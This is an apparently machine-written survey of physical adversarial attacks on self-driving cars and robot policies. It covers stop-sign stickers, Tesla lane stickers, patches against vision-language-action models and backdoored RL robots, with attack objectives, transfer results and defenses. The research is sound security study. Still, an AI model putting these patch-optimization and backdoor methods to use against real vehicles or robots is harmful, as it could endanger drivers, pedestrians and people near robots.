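Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested five full-size stop signs made with three published attacks: RP2 (the sticker method of Eykholt and colleagues) and the later SIB and FTE. They put the signs at the roadside, where a driver would pass them, and filmed them with a phone from 45 meters down to 4, whereas earlier experimenters had moved the camera straight toward the sign.

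The RP2 sign had the highest success rate of the five, at 71.2%. The table shows how often its target, the object detector YOLO v2, detected the sign.

| Distance | Unaltered sign | Sign with RP2 stickers |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–45 m | 0% | 0.1% or less |

The 71.2% is the average miss rate over nine distance ranges, and in five of them the detector never found the unaltered sign either. By the same measure, the unaltered sign would have a miss rate of 66.4%. The stickers had a clear effect only within 10 meters of the sign, where a car at normal speed can hardly stop in time.

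Between 30 and 35 meters, YOLO v5 found the unaltered sign in 52.3% of frames and the altered FTE sign in 3.9%. Between 15 and 20 meters, it found the FTE sign almost every time. Printed patterns can therefore fool a detector from the road, but only over a limited range of distances.

### Making the pattern without the car's own model

Manufacturers keep their recognition models secret, so an attacker has to optimize an attack pattern on a substitute model. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested how well such patterns transfer to four production cars from model years 2023 and 2024. To protect the manufacturers, the paper lists five cars without identifying the four tested: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

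The experimenters used the same three attacks, each optimized on two surrogate detectors, to make stickers meant to hide a stop sign or a 25 mph sign from detection. Two of the cars recognize stop signs and three recognize speed limits, which gives 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, car and sign. They tested each combination three times, driving at 5 mph across the roof of a parking structure.

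Stickers hid the sign in only 2 of the 30 combinations, or 6.67%, whereas the original papers had reported an average transfer rate of 51.6%. Both successes hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs, and no sticker hid a speed limit sign. FTE had transferred in 89.8% of the original tests and had fooled an unnamed commercial car, but it failed in every combination.

Three runs are too few to rule out an attack that sometimes works, because a sticker that succeeds 60% of the time would still fail all three runs about 6% of the time. The experimenters estimate that their results cover at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but that figure counts all sales of the five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four of those brands.

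The test counted an attack as successful if the sign did not appear on the car's display when it should have. It didn't measure whether any car drove differently.

### From a missed sign to a missed stop

A driving system rarely acts on a single image. A tracker links detections from successive images and keeps an object on its list for a while after the detector loses it. Wang, Luo and colleagues fed the detection rates from their roadside videos into a simulated car with a tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo system and standard controllers. In ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph, none of the five attacks made the car cross the stop line.

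They give two reasons, both about how earlier attackers optimized their patterns. The first is that expectation over transformation usually samples the sign's apparent size evenly, but the sizes seen in a real approach are not evenly distributed. At constant speed, the car spends equal time on every meter, and the sign's width in the image, *s*, is inversely proportional to its distance, so the number of frames in which the sign has size *s* is proportional to 1/*s*². A car driving from 40 meters to 10 meters away spends half of its time beyond 25 meters, where the sign is less than 1.6 times its starting size. If sizes are sampled evenly between one and four times the starting size, only 20% of the samples fall below 1.6 times.

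Second, earlier attackers did not model the vehicle's motion. Once the car is closer to the sign than its braking distance, hiding the sign no longer matters. At 30 mph this distance is about 15 meters, so the attack must remove the sign from the tracker's list before the car gets that close. Under the SIB attack, YOLO v3 still detected the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 meters.

The improved method, *SysAdv*, samples sizes with probability proportional to 1/*s*² and only within the distances that affect whether the car stops. The table gives the share of ten simulated runs in which the car crossed the line.

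| Attack and detector | Speed | Original | Realistic sizes only | Critical distances only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 35 mph | 0% | 30% | 40% | 100% |

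The average is about 70%. Slow cars are harder to attack because they can brake later, so the sign must stay hidden until they are closer. The 10% entry also needed an extra smoothness penalty. The comparison omits faster speeds for the two older detectors because the simulated car overran the line at those speeds even without an attack. However, no such violations appear in the first measurement.

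The finding that ordinary attacks have no effect also depends on the car's settings. At 35 mph, with gentler braking and Autoware's tracker settings, the original stickers from the FTE attack on YOLO v5 caused violations in 50% of runs. With hard braking, the rate was zero. A car braking gently from that speed must start to slow down about 36 meters before the line, where the stickers already hide the sign.

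Attacks that hide pedestrians worked better even before *SysAdv*. An earlier attack printed on a T-shirt caused collisions in 47% of simulated runs on average, and *SysAdv* raised this to 82%. The results include no collision rate for an ordinary shirt.

The simulation may underestimate attacks in one respect. It drops detections at random, so a 60% success rate produces scattered misses that a tracker can easily fill in. Real misses probably come in longer runs, because consecutive images look alike.

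Shen and colleagues found similar results when they tested three stop-sign attacks on their simulation platform, PASS, in 45 combinations of speed, lighting and weather. Two attacks never caused a violation. The third, ShapeShifter, hid the sign in more than 90% of frames within 10 meters, but the car ran the sign only at 10 mph. At higher speeds, the tracker had already registered the sign from farther away, so the car still stopped.

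The team compared simulated detections of the ShapeShifter sign with 20 real drives and found an average correlation of 0.75. The comparison supports the simulated detector but didn't test whether the whole car would react the same way. The simulation studies and the test of production cars share several authors, so independent replication would strengthen the evidence.

### Signs that a car remembers

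Wang, Xie and colleagues found a stronger form of memory in three of the four production cars they tested. They showed a parked car a sign for one second, hid the sign for up to a minute, then drove the car past the place where it had stood. In every trial, the three cars still treated the sign as present, whereas an ordinary tracker drops an object within about three seconds.

A sticker must therefore hide the sign at every moment when the car could detect it. If *fⱼ* is the chance that the attack works at moment *j*, and the moments are independent, the chance of hiding the sign throughout is

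*P*(hidden) = *f*₁ · *f*₂ · … · *f*ₘ,  with *m* = *d* / (*v* · *t*)

where *d* is the distance over which the car can detect the sign, *v* its speed and *t* the shortest glimpse it needs to remember the sign. A false sign has to work only once, so for an attack that adds one,

*P*(appears) = 1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂) … (1 − *f*ₘ)

Suppose a car takes 20 images per second and needs to detect a sign in only one of them. Over 2.5 seconds, or 34 meters at 30 mph, it has 50 chances. If a sticker has a 95% chance of hiding the sign in each image, independently of the others, it hides the sign in all 50 with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%.

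| Detection moments | Hiding a sign, 95% success at each | Adding a false sign, 5% success at each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 23% |
| 22 | 32% | 68% |
| 50 | 8% | 92% |

The moments aren't independent, since a sticker that works in one image will probably work in the next. If they were perfectly linked, the sticker would hide the sign in 95% of approaches, so the true rate is between 8% and 95%.

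With this correction, the RP2 stickers' average success against YOLO v2 falls from 56.8% to 6.6%. For SIB patterns made on a surrogate, the estimated success rate is 12.4% for hiding a sign and 64.2% for adding one. The experimenters didn't test false signs on the production cars.

Memory doesn't explain all the failures on those cars. The one car without memory resisted all six stickers, and the car that two stickers fooled had it. Poor transfer from the surrogates is the more likely cause of most failures. The low test speed may also have hurt the attacks. At 5 mph, an approach from 50 meters lasts 22 seconds, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 mph, so each sticker had many more chances to fail.

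### Where errors die out or grow inside a vehicle

*How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, the 2025 review of sensor attacks, traces errors through the whole chain from sensing to control. The same component can suppress one error and amplify another:

| Stage | How an error dies out | How an error grows |
|---|---|---|
| Combining sensors | The camera still reports an object missing from the lidar data | The disturbed sensor outweighs the others |
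| Tracking | The tracker bridges a few missed detections | The tracker also bridges gaps in a false object |
| Prediction | Apollo smooths an object's past path and may not predict the path of a slow object | A small error in position becomes a false collision course |
| Localization | Other sensors correct the car's position | An error in the car's position displaces every object around it |

Tracking thus makes real signs hard to hide and false objects easier to maintain. Prediction can also help attackers. With their equipment, it is difficult to fake a lidar object right in front of a car because a close object should return many points. A moving phantom farther away can have the same effect if the car predicts that the phantom will cross its path.

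The review demonstrates some of these effects on recorded drives. Switching a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second made the tracker discard the car's history, and the system stopped predicting the car's movement. Delaying the lidar by one second made a detector that combines lidar and cameras miss a vehicle 10 meters ahead. These are single examples, so they show that such failures can happen but not how often.

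Only 4 of the 59 attacks on object detection or localization in the review had been tested against combined sensors, so the success rates of the other 55 don't account for one of the main obstacles an attacker would face. According to the review, a camera attack involving a traffic sign can also fail if the car's map already contains the sign.

### Three stickers and a Tesla

The best-known test on a production car, described in Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), attacked a Tesla's driver-assistance system with a false lane instead of a hidden object. Leftlane News' *Researchers use 'small stickers' on road to send Tesla Autopilot off course* reports that the lab first tried to make Autopilot lose the lane and concluded that its lane recognition had "good robustness". The article suggests that Tesla had trained the system on broken and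 partly covered lines, and that this made it more likely to accept false ones.

Three small stickers on the road made a Tesla Model S 75 steer into the opposite lane, according to CyberScoop's *‘Small stickers’ were enough to trick a Tesla’s autopilot*. The test is direct evidence that a fooled model can steer a real car. It is weaker evidence about what an outsider could do, because the lab that ran it already had full control of the Autopilot computer and could study it from the inside. The computer was also running software version 18.6.1, which is now years out of date.

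Tesla called the attack unrealistic because a driver can override Autopilot at any time, according to MIT Technology Review's *Hackers trick Tesla's Autopilot into veering towards oncoming traffic*. But overriding it prevents the attack only if the driver has time to react. In simulation, the dirt patches described earlier pushed a car out of its lane in under a second, well below a typical reaction time.

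### Time in view

A stop sign is a convenient target because every car on the road has to pass it, and the attacker needs only a few minutes alone with it. Stickers on the sign matter only during a short part of a car's approach, but they must work for almost all of it. YOLO v5 begins to detect an unaltered sign at about 40 meters, and a car at 35 mph needs about 20 meters to stop under hard braking. The car covers the 20 meters between those points in 1.3 seconds, enough time for a camera to take about 26 images at 20 per second.

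Attacks on moving objects and sensors are harder to carry out. The 2025 review cites work in which misleading a car's prediction of another vehicle for six frames was much harder than misleading it for one. The roadside lidar tests showed that a laser can keep up with a moving car, but someone has to aim it.

Another vehicle can carry the pattern. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), the attacker's car displays adversarial patches on a screen in view of the victim car's camera. The attack, called JackZebra, is meant to lead the victim car along a route the attacker chooses while the victim car appears to drive normally. The screen can stay in view longer than a roadside sign, but the attacker has to stay near the victim car for the whole diversion.

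### Policies without a tracker

The simulated cars that kept stopping for the altered signs had a separate tracker, and three of the production cars stored signs as distinct objects. An end-to-end policy need not do either, so misleading camera images could change its steering without confirmation from a separate component. The negative results on stop signs might therefore not apply to end-to-end policies, which the 2025 review explicitly excludes.

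Painted lines made an end-to-end policy crash in the CARLA simulator, which gives this argument some support. *Off the Rails* tested one patch against newer planners on recorded scenes. On one driving log, the collision rate of two planners rose from 16.7% to 33.3%. These rates would fit an increase from one collision to two in six scenes, so the doubling may reflect very few collisions. The patch never made the planners leave the road or drive the wrong way. For one planner, DiffusionDrive, the share of scenes with a dangerously short time to collision rose from 4.9% to 22.8%, which suggests that the patch affected more than a few unlucky scenes.

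*AD²* (2026), described earlier, reports that disturbing only some of the camera images significantly degrades end-to-end agents. This would be expected if the agents had no memory to fill the gaps. However, the tests simulated interference with the cameras and did not use printed patterns.

End-to-end policies can also have memory, such as several past images or a learned internal state. Whether this memory works like a tracker depends on how the policy was trained, and an attacker may be able to corrupt it.

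*Beyond Crash* comes closest to a physical test. It attacked two driving agents and ran its hardware experiments on a Donkey Car, a small hobby vehicle with one front camera, on two indoor tracks. The car has no lidar or map to check the camera against, and it moves far more slowly than traffic. It would be more informative to drive a full-size car past the same printed patch with a modular system and then with an end-to-end policy, and compare how often a misleading image leads to a wrong maneuver.

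## Whether attacks on robots carry over to other models and real hardware

An attacker usually makes a pattern with one model and one set of images, then uses it on a robot that differs from both. The attack may have to cross three gaps:

- The model gap separates the surrogate from the policy the robot runs.
- The image gap separates the images behind the pattern from what the robot's camera records. One set may be simulated and the other real.
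- The machine gap separates a fooled policy from a moving machine, whose controller may limit its speed, smooth its commands or stop it before an obstacle.

As with the four premises for cars, the same attack has to cross every gap that applies. The Anki robot's patch faced no model gap because the experimenters made it with the robot's own policy. But even a small difference between models can matter. One of the drone patches had four times the loss on the drone's compressed network when its makers optimized it on the original network rather than on the compressed one.

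### Attacking features instead of actions

OpenVLA chooses actions from bins and π0 does not, so a patch that pushes OpenVLA toward the wrong bin may do nothing to π0. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, therefore attack an earlier stage. (This is not the team that tested lasers and sound on robot arms.) Their method, UPA-RFAS, targets the features that the model computes from an image. The attacker maximizes

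*J* = ‖ *z̃* − *z* ‖₁ + λ · *C*

*C* = − average over *i* of ln [ exp( cos(*z*ᵢ, *z̃*ᵢ) / τ ) / Σⱼ exp( cos(*z*ᵢ, *z̃*ⱼ) / τ ) ]

where *z* holds the features of a clean image and *z̃* those of the same image with the patch. The first term is the total size of the change. *C* grows as each patched image becomes less similar to its own clean version, compared with the other patched images, so it controls the direction of the change.

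The argument for transfer assumes that a linear map *A* roughly converts the surrogate's features into the victim's. If so,

‖ Δ*g* ‖ ≥ σ · ‖ Δ*z* ‖ − ε

Here Δ*z* and Δ*g* are the changes that the patch makes to the surrogate's and victim's features, σ is the smallest factor by which *A* stretches any direction, and ε limits the error of the linear approximation. A large change in the surrogate's features then forces a change in the victim's. Lu and colleagues found that a linear map explained about 65% of the variation in the victim's features. They also concluded that the two models share a low-dimensional set of directions. If some directions in the surrogate have no counterpart in the victim, σ is close to zero and the bound guarantees almost nothing. The patch then has to change the surrogate's features along a shared direction, and only experiments can establish whether it does.

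UPA-RFAS adds two terms for VLAs. The attention term looks at the 30% of instruction words that attend most to the clean image and measures how the patch changes their attention:

*L*att = *d*patch − 0.8 · max(0, *d*other) − max( 0, 0.1 − (*d*patch − *d*top) )

The three *d* values are the increases in attention to the patch, to the rest of the image, and to the part outside the patch that gains most. The term is largest when the words turn to the patch and away from everything else. The image-text mismatch term is

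*L*mis = ln Σₖ exp( *v* · *p*ₖ / τ ) − 0.5 · *v* · *t*

where *v* is the patch's average feature, *t* represents the current instruction, and each *p*ₖ represents a phrase such as "pick up" or "left". It makes the patch resemble some command other than the one the robot has received. The attack also adds a faint change to each training image that weakens the patch, so that the patch has to work against a slightly hardened surrogate.

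Most of the transfer comes from the feature objective. OpenVLA-OFT completed 61.5% of its simulated tasks under the full attack and 85.75% under the attack without that objective. Dropping the attention term, the mismatch term or the hardening step raised the success rate by 0.75 to 2 points, which could easily be chance with 400 runs per version.

Phrases with only verbs gave a success rate of 71.25% and phrases with only directions gave 75%, both worse for the attacker than using no mismatch term. This may be because badly chosen phrases weaken the attack, or because separately optimized patches vary a lot in strength.

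### How far the patch carries

Lu and colleagues made one set of patches from simulated images and another from BridgeData V2, a dataset of real robot recordings. They label the second set "physical", but they tested both sets in the LIBERO simulator. The table gives task success for the second set. The rows for OpenVLA and π0 come from the supplement to *When Robots Obey the Patch*.

| Victim | No patch | Strongest competing patch | UPA-RFAS | Share of successes UPA-RFAS removed |
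|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, fine-tuned on LIBERO | 76.5% | 0.0% | 2.75% | 96% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all suites | 98.25% | 65.0% | 40.25% | 59% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model per suite | 97.0% | 84.5% | 61.5% | 37% |
| π0 | 92.0% | 89.0% | 83.5% | 9% |

The patch was made using the base OpenVLA model as a surrogate, and it weakens as the victim model becomes less similar to that surrogate. π0 differs from OpenVLA in its architecture, its training data and the way it produces actions. On π0, the patch's 5.5-point lead over the strongest competing patch is slightly more than chance would explain, but the attack mostly failed, since the robot still succeeded in 83.5% of runs. With one competing patch, π0 succeeded in 93.5% of runs, more than with no patch, which suggests how noisy these figures are. The transfer tests also did not include a random patch for comparison, so some of the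 9% effect may come from covering part of the image.

A larger patch can recover some of the effectiveness an attack loses when it is used on a different model. Against OpenVLA-OFT, the task success rate fell from 79.75% with a patch covering 3% of the image to 61.5% at 5% and 20.75% at 10%.

The gap between simulated and real images also appears in these results. Patches made from simulated images cut the all-suite OpenVLA-OFT model's success rate to 5.75%, while patches made from real recordings left it at 40.25%.

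### Imitating the robot's own arm

In *VLA-Hijack*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) focus on the image gap. They made patches from BridgeData V2 images with the base OpenVLA model, then tested them in LIBERO on twelve victim models: four fine-tuned versions each of OpenVLA, UniVLA and CronusVLA. UniVLA learns a shared code for actions from videos, and CronusVLA predicts continuous actions from several images at once. They ran 500 episodes per patch on each victim.

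Earlier attacks reached average failure rates of 18% to 21%, lower than the 23.45% reached by an unoptimized picture of a robot arm. The table gives the averages for each type of victim.

| Patch | OpenVLA | UniVLA | CronusVLA | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.55% | 5.05% | 8.25% | 12.95% |
| Random noise | 31.85% | 6.85% | 9.55% | 16.08% |
| Strongest earlier attack | 40.45% | 10.40% | 12.20% | 21.02% |
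| Picture of a robot arm | 50.05% | 10.30% | 10.00% | 23.45% |
| VLA-Hijack | 99.75% | 73.50% | 17.80% | 63.68% |

Fu and colleagues attribute the transfer to the fact that all these models, though they encode actions differently, have learned to recognize the robot's arm. A VLA's actions are mostly changes in position, so the model has to find its arm in the image before it can work out how to move the arm to an object. A patch that a model mistakes for the arm would therefore make it plan from the wrong starting point.

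VLA-Hijack tries to bring this about in two ways at once. It minimizes

*L* = Σ *W* · cos( *Z*patch, *Z*clean ) / Σ *W* + 0.2 · *L*inject

where *Z*patch and *Z*clean are the features of the image with and without the patch, summed over positions. The weight *W* runs from 1 to 3 and is highest where the model's attention is strongest. Minimizing the first part erases the features the model relied on most. *L*inject makes the patch's own features resemble a robot arm. Every five steps it switches between two targets: words such as "robot" and "claw", and the average features of the arm in clean images.

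When Fu and colleagues removed the part of their attack that erases the original features, transfer fell almost to the level of the baselines, so making the patch look like an arm is not enough. In their examples, the model attends strongly to the target object as well as the arm, so the attack probably erases the features of both. A robot that can no longer find its target would also fail, so the failure rate doesn't directly test whether the model mistakes the patch for the arm. A direct test would be to record whether the arm moves as though it were at the patch's position.

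The arm picture gives the explanation only partial support. On OpenVLA it beat every earlier attack, but on UniVLA it did no better than the strongest of them, and on CronusVLA it did worse. Patches from earlier attacks often look like a gripper, and Lu and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from this resemblance, taking it as a sign that the patch is fitted to one robot and will transfer poorly. Neither team tested the other's patch. In both teams' ablations, pushing the image features away from their normal values contributed most to transfer.

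The baselines in Fu and colleagues' comparison also look weak. UADA patches for the three position numbers, made from the same real recordings, caused OpenVLA to fail in about 36% of runs, but UADA's designers and the supplement to *When Robots Obey the Patch* both report 100%. Fu and colleagues compared the attacks after 500 optimization steps, which may have been too few for UADA. The tripling of the failure rate over earlier attacks therefore depends partly on how they ran those attacks. The drop to 17.8% on CronusVLA is a clearer limit on how universal the arm patch is, because it doesn't depend on a comparison with other attacks.

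### Speed limits, smoothing and collision avoidance

The machine gap matters most for wheeled and legged robots whose manufacturers put a safety layer between the policy and the motors. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Guided Backdoor Attacks in Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, the first version of the TurtleBot3 study, write the executed command as

*ã* = *C*( π(*o*) )

where *C* enforces speed limits, smooths the commands and avoids collisions. Their policy came from reinforcement learning, and its training data contained a backdoor. Three earlier backdoor methods, developed on simulated agents, made the real robot carry out the attacker's behavior in only 21.3%, 34.5% and 57.0% of trials. Huang and colleagues attribute the weakness largely to the safety layer and call the effect attenuation.

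A small calculation shows what smoothing can do. Suppose the controller moves the robot's speed a fifth of the way toward each new command:

*v*ₖ₊₁ = *v*ₖ + 0.2 · (*a*ₖ − *v*ₖ)

With smoothing, a false command produces 20% of its intended change in speed after one step, 67% after five and 89% after ten. Smoothing therefore suppresses brief errors but does little against a patch that stays in view. A speed limit reduces extreme commands but doesn't stop a wrong turn at normal speed. Collision avoidance can protect better, because on the TurtleBot3 it uses lidar, which a patch on the floor doesn't affect.

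The experiments don't isolate this effect, because Huang and colleagues report no simulated rates for the same policies, no trial counts and no test with the safety layer off. Some of the loss probably comes from differences between simulated and real images. Their own method reached 83.5% with the same safety layer, but fell to 43.4% when they trained it with one fixed patch instead of varied ones, and to 56.7% without simulated changes in viewpoint and lighting. In one photographed run, the robot drove into an obstacle with collision avoidance switched on.

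Other results suggest that the gap between simulated and real robots can be narrow. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) reports that backdoors planted in simulation triggered harmful behavior on real robots in two tasks. The simulated scenes were nearly identical to the real ones by design, so the images differed little too. The attack on the walking ANYmal robot altered no images, and its results on hardware matched the simulation.

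Smoothing and mechanical slack in robot arms may also absorb some errors. The supplement to *When Robots Obey the Patch* gives this as one reason for the weaker results of patches made from real recordings. But it can't explain the results in the paper's tables, because those victim models ran in the same simulator as the others.

### AttackVLA on a Franka arm

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttackVLA*, ran many published attacks on the same three VLAs. In simulation, TMA, a patch that tries to stop the arm moving along chosen axes, made OpenVLA fail in 100% of runs, SpatialVLA in 54.65% and π0-FAST in 24.75%. The patch may have had almost no effect on π0-FAST, because backdoored versions of that model failed in 22% to 25% of runs with no trigger in view. Li and colleagues suggest that models with simple action bins, like OpenVLA, are easier to attack.

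Li and colleagues then printed the TMA patch and placed it in front of a Franka arm running π0-FAST. The arm failed in 42.5% of trials. They count this as evidence that the attack works on hardware, but they give no failure rate without the patch. The backdoored models on the same arm succeeded in 60% of trials without a trigger, so a failure rate of about 40% could be normal for this arm. An untampered model might have done better, in which case the patch had some effect. They also warn that it's hard to tell an attack's effect from a model's own failures.

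Two backdoors in the same test differed in how well they carried over to the real arm. TabVLA, which makes the gripper open when a trigger is in view, succeeded in 94% of simulated runs on π0-FAST with a visual trigger and in 20% on the real arm. However, the trigger changed from a red dot in the image to a blue cube on the table, so the drop combines the effect of changing the trigger with the effect of moving to real hardware. BackdoorVLA, which makes the arm carry out a whole sequence of actions chosen by the attacker, succeeded in 48% of runs in simulation and 50% on the arm. Its trigger includes the word "magic" in the instruction, which doesn't have to pass through a camera.

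Li and colleagues ran 200 hardware trials in total but don't say how many tested each attack. If 40 of the trials tested TMA, its rate of 42.5% would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

### Simulation and hardware side by side

The table covers robot-arm tests with both a simulated and a physical result. The simulated failure rates are averages over the LIBERO suites.

| Attack | Failure in simulation | Failure on hardware | Failure on the same hardware without the attack | Hardware trials |
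|---|---|---|---|---|
| UADA patch | 100% | Just over 43% | Not reported | 100 |
| Patch from a run's first 30 frames | 81% | 88% and 92% | 28% and 42% | 50 per task and condition |
| Tex3D object textures | 88% | About 67% | Not reported | 100 per task |
| DURA patch | 100% | Arm stopped when the patch appeared | Arm resumed when it was gone | Not reported |
| *One Patch, Many Policies* | 68% | Patch disrupted the robot | Not reported | Not reported |
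| UPA-RFAS patch | 17% to 97% with patches from real recordings, depending on the victim | 100% | Not reported | 3 tasks, 3 times each |
| TMA patch in AttackVLA | 25% | 42.5% | Not reported | 200 for all attacks together |
| Projected light on π0, from *Phantom Menace* | 9% | 90% | 0% | 10 |

Attacks can be weaker or stronger on real hardware than in simulation. The UADA and Tex3D rates fell on hardware, but the projected light did far more harm to the real arm than to the simulated one.

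Only the first-frames patch and the projected light have reported failure rates for the same arm with and without the attack. In both cases the difference is too large to be due to chance, so these small tests show that the attacks can work on hardware, but they give only a rough estimate of how often. Nine failures in ten trials are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. Small samples also make it hard to rank attacks. If one attack caused eight failures in ten trials and another caused four, chance could easily explain the difference.

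More trials can't show how much an attack contributed unless the failure rate without the attack is also known. With 100 trials, the arm's true failure rate under the UADA patch lies between about 33% and 53%. But if the arm normally failed as often as the one in the first-frames test, the patch caused only 2% to 21% of the runs that would have succeeded to fail.

The largest claim comes from the UPA-RFAS test, in which a printed patch was meant to work on a real arm running a model the attacker didn't have. The robot failed in every run, wherever the patch was placed. Nine failures in nine runs would put the true failure rate above roughly two thirds. In simulation, the same method removed only 9% of π0's successes but 96% of OpenVLA's, so a result this strong would be unsurprising if the arm ran a close relative of OpenVLA but hard to explain if it ran something like π0.

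## Defenses for policies that act on camera and sensor input

Patches often lose their effect when the victim model changes, so a patch made before a policy is retrained may fail afterward even if the retrained policy is just as easy to attack. A fair test of a defense therefore uses an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the defense in full and optimizes the patch against it.

Defenders can retrain the policy, prove a limit on what an attack can do, gather more views before acting, or detect an attack and limit the harm.

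### Training against the worst allowed observation

Huan Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, describe the attacked agent with a state-adversarial Markov decision process. At every step an adversary replaces the true state *s* with some *ŝ* from an allowed set *B*(*s*). The policy acts on *ŝ*, but the world continues from *s*. The value of a fixed policy against its worst adversary is

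*V*(*s*) = min over *ŝ* in *B*(*s*) of Σₐ π(*a* | *ŝ*) · Σ*s′* *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) · [ *r* + γ *V*(*s′*) ]

Here π(*a* | *ŝ*) is the probability that the policy chooses action *a* given the false state *ŝ*, *P* is the probability of the next state *s′*, *r* is the reward, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count less. The false state appears only inside the policy, so the attack changes the observation but not the physics.

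Huan Zhang and colleagues prove that the value an adversary can remove is at most

α · max over *s* and *ŝ* in *B*(*s*) of *D*( π(· | *s*), π(· | *ŝ*) )

where *D* measures how much the policy's action probabilities change, and α depends on γ and the largest possible reward. They therefore add a penalty during training whenever a state in *B*(*s*) would change the policy's actions.

The protection covers only observations in *B*(*s*). The experiments let every number in the observation change by at most a small ε, whereas a patch makes large changes to a small area. For a camera image of 224 × 224 pixels with three color values per pixel, each between 0 and 1, an ε of 8/255 limits the change to the whole image to a Euclidean size of about 12. A patch of 50 × 50 pixels that changes each of its color values by 0.5 has a size of about 43, and each of those changes is about 16 times the limit.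 With ε at 0.5 the set would include this patch, but the adversary could then turn any image into uniform gray, and the policy would learn to ignore its camera.

A better choice of *B*(*s*) contains all images that differ from the true one only inside a single window. The formula allows this, but training becomes harder because the adversary has to search over the window's position as well as its contents. The adversary can also choose a new pattern at every step, so a policy that withstands it would also withstand a fixed printed patch.

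### EDPA and the defense that goes with it

Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, train against patches directly. Their attack, EDPA, is one of the patches that DRIFT later outperformed. A VLA's image encoder divides the picture into *N* tiles and produces a list of features *z*ᵢ for each. A text encoder does the same for the *M* word pieces of the instruction, giving *w*ⱼ. EDPA uses two losses. The first, *L*contrast, has the same form as the term *C* in UPA-RFAS but compares the tiles of one image instead of different images. It grows as each tile's features become less similar to their clean version, compared with the features of other tiles. The second is

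*L*align = (1/*NM*) Σᵢ Σⱼ | cos(*z*ᵢ, *w*ⱼ) − cos(*z̃*ᵢ, *w*ⱼ) |

where *z̃*ᵢ holds the features of tile *i* in the image with the patch. It measures how much the patch changes the match between tiles and words, which the model needs in order to connect "the red mug" with the right part of the image. The attacker rescales the losses to a common range and maximizes 0.8 · *L*contrast + 0.2 · *L*align over up to 50,000 rounds.

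EDPA needs the parameters of the two encoders, but not those of the large model behind them or any knowledge of the robot. "Model-agnostic" in the title means the same method works on different VLAs. Xu and colleagues made a separate patch for each victim model, so their results are not evidence that a patch transfers between models. The table gives failure rates averaged over the four LIBERO suites.

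| Model | No patch | Random patch | EDPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 25.3% | 46.7% | 100% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 2.8% | 14.3% | 64.8% |
| π0 | 14.7% | 19.4% | 46.1% |

OpenVLA-OFT and π0 use two cameras, and the experimenters put a different patch in each camera's image because they couldn't work out how a single patch would look in both. A real attacker would need two objects, each visible to only one camera, to reproduce this.

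The defense retrains only the image encoder. If *E*₀ is the original encoder and *E* the new one, it minimizes

½ ‖ *E*(*v*) − *E*₀(*v*) ‖² + ½ ‖ *E*(*v* ⊕ *p*) − *E*₀(*v*) ‖²

averaged over images *v*. The first term keeps the features of clean images as they were, so the rest of the VLA can stay unchanged. The second teaches the encoder to produce the clean features even when a patch *p* is in the picture. The patches come from every intermediate stage of an EDPA optimization, which restarts from noise every 1,000 rounds so that the encoder doesn't adapt to one pattern.

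| Attack on OpenVLA | Failure, original encoder | Failure, retrained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% | 26.8% |
| Random patch | 46.7% | 27.2% |
| UPA | 97.4% | 61.4% |
| EDPA | 100% | 65.8% |
| UADA | 97.4% | 78.3% |

The retrained encoder almost eliminates the effect of a random patch, with little loss of normal performance. However, EDPA's optimized patches still cause 53% of otherwise successful runs to fail. The defense is less effective on long tasks. On LIBERO-Long, the robot failed in 91.2% of runs under EDPA even after retraining.

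The main text doesn't mention optimizing the patches again on the retrained encoder. If the experimenters reused the old ones, an adaptive attack would probably do more damage than the table shows. Xu and colleagues also point out that a training patch can cover the object the robot needs, in which case the loss trains the encoder to reproduce features of an object it can't see.

### Protecting attention with VLAGuard

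Yin and Zhang (2026), in *VLAGuard*, argue that matching all features equally doesn't protect the ones a robot needs for grasping. When a VLA computes an action, it gathers information from the image tiles with attention weights that sum to 1, so a patch that draws most of the weight leaves little for the gripper and the target. Their attack, VASA, mainly maximizes the average attention from the action outputs to the tiles under the patch. It averages over rotations of up to 30 degrees, changes of scale and small shifts.

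The defense trains a copy of the model, the student, on images with VASA patches, while the frozen original, the teacher, receives the same images without them. Only the student's image encoder changes. It minimizes

*L* = 0.5 · *L*feature + *L*attention + 0.3 · *L*geometry + 0.3 · *L*time

*L*attention measures how far the student's attention weights differ from the teacher's at each step, for the outputs that determine the action. *L*feature keeps the student's features similar to the teacher's, *L*geometry preserves the relations between tiles that matter for the instruction, and *L*time makes the student's attention shift between steps as the teacher's does. Yin and Zhang added the last term because a model that fixes on a patch tends to stay fixed on it. These terms are used only in training, so the finished policy has no filter or detector and runs at its normal speed.

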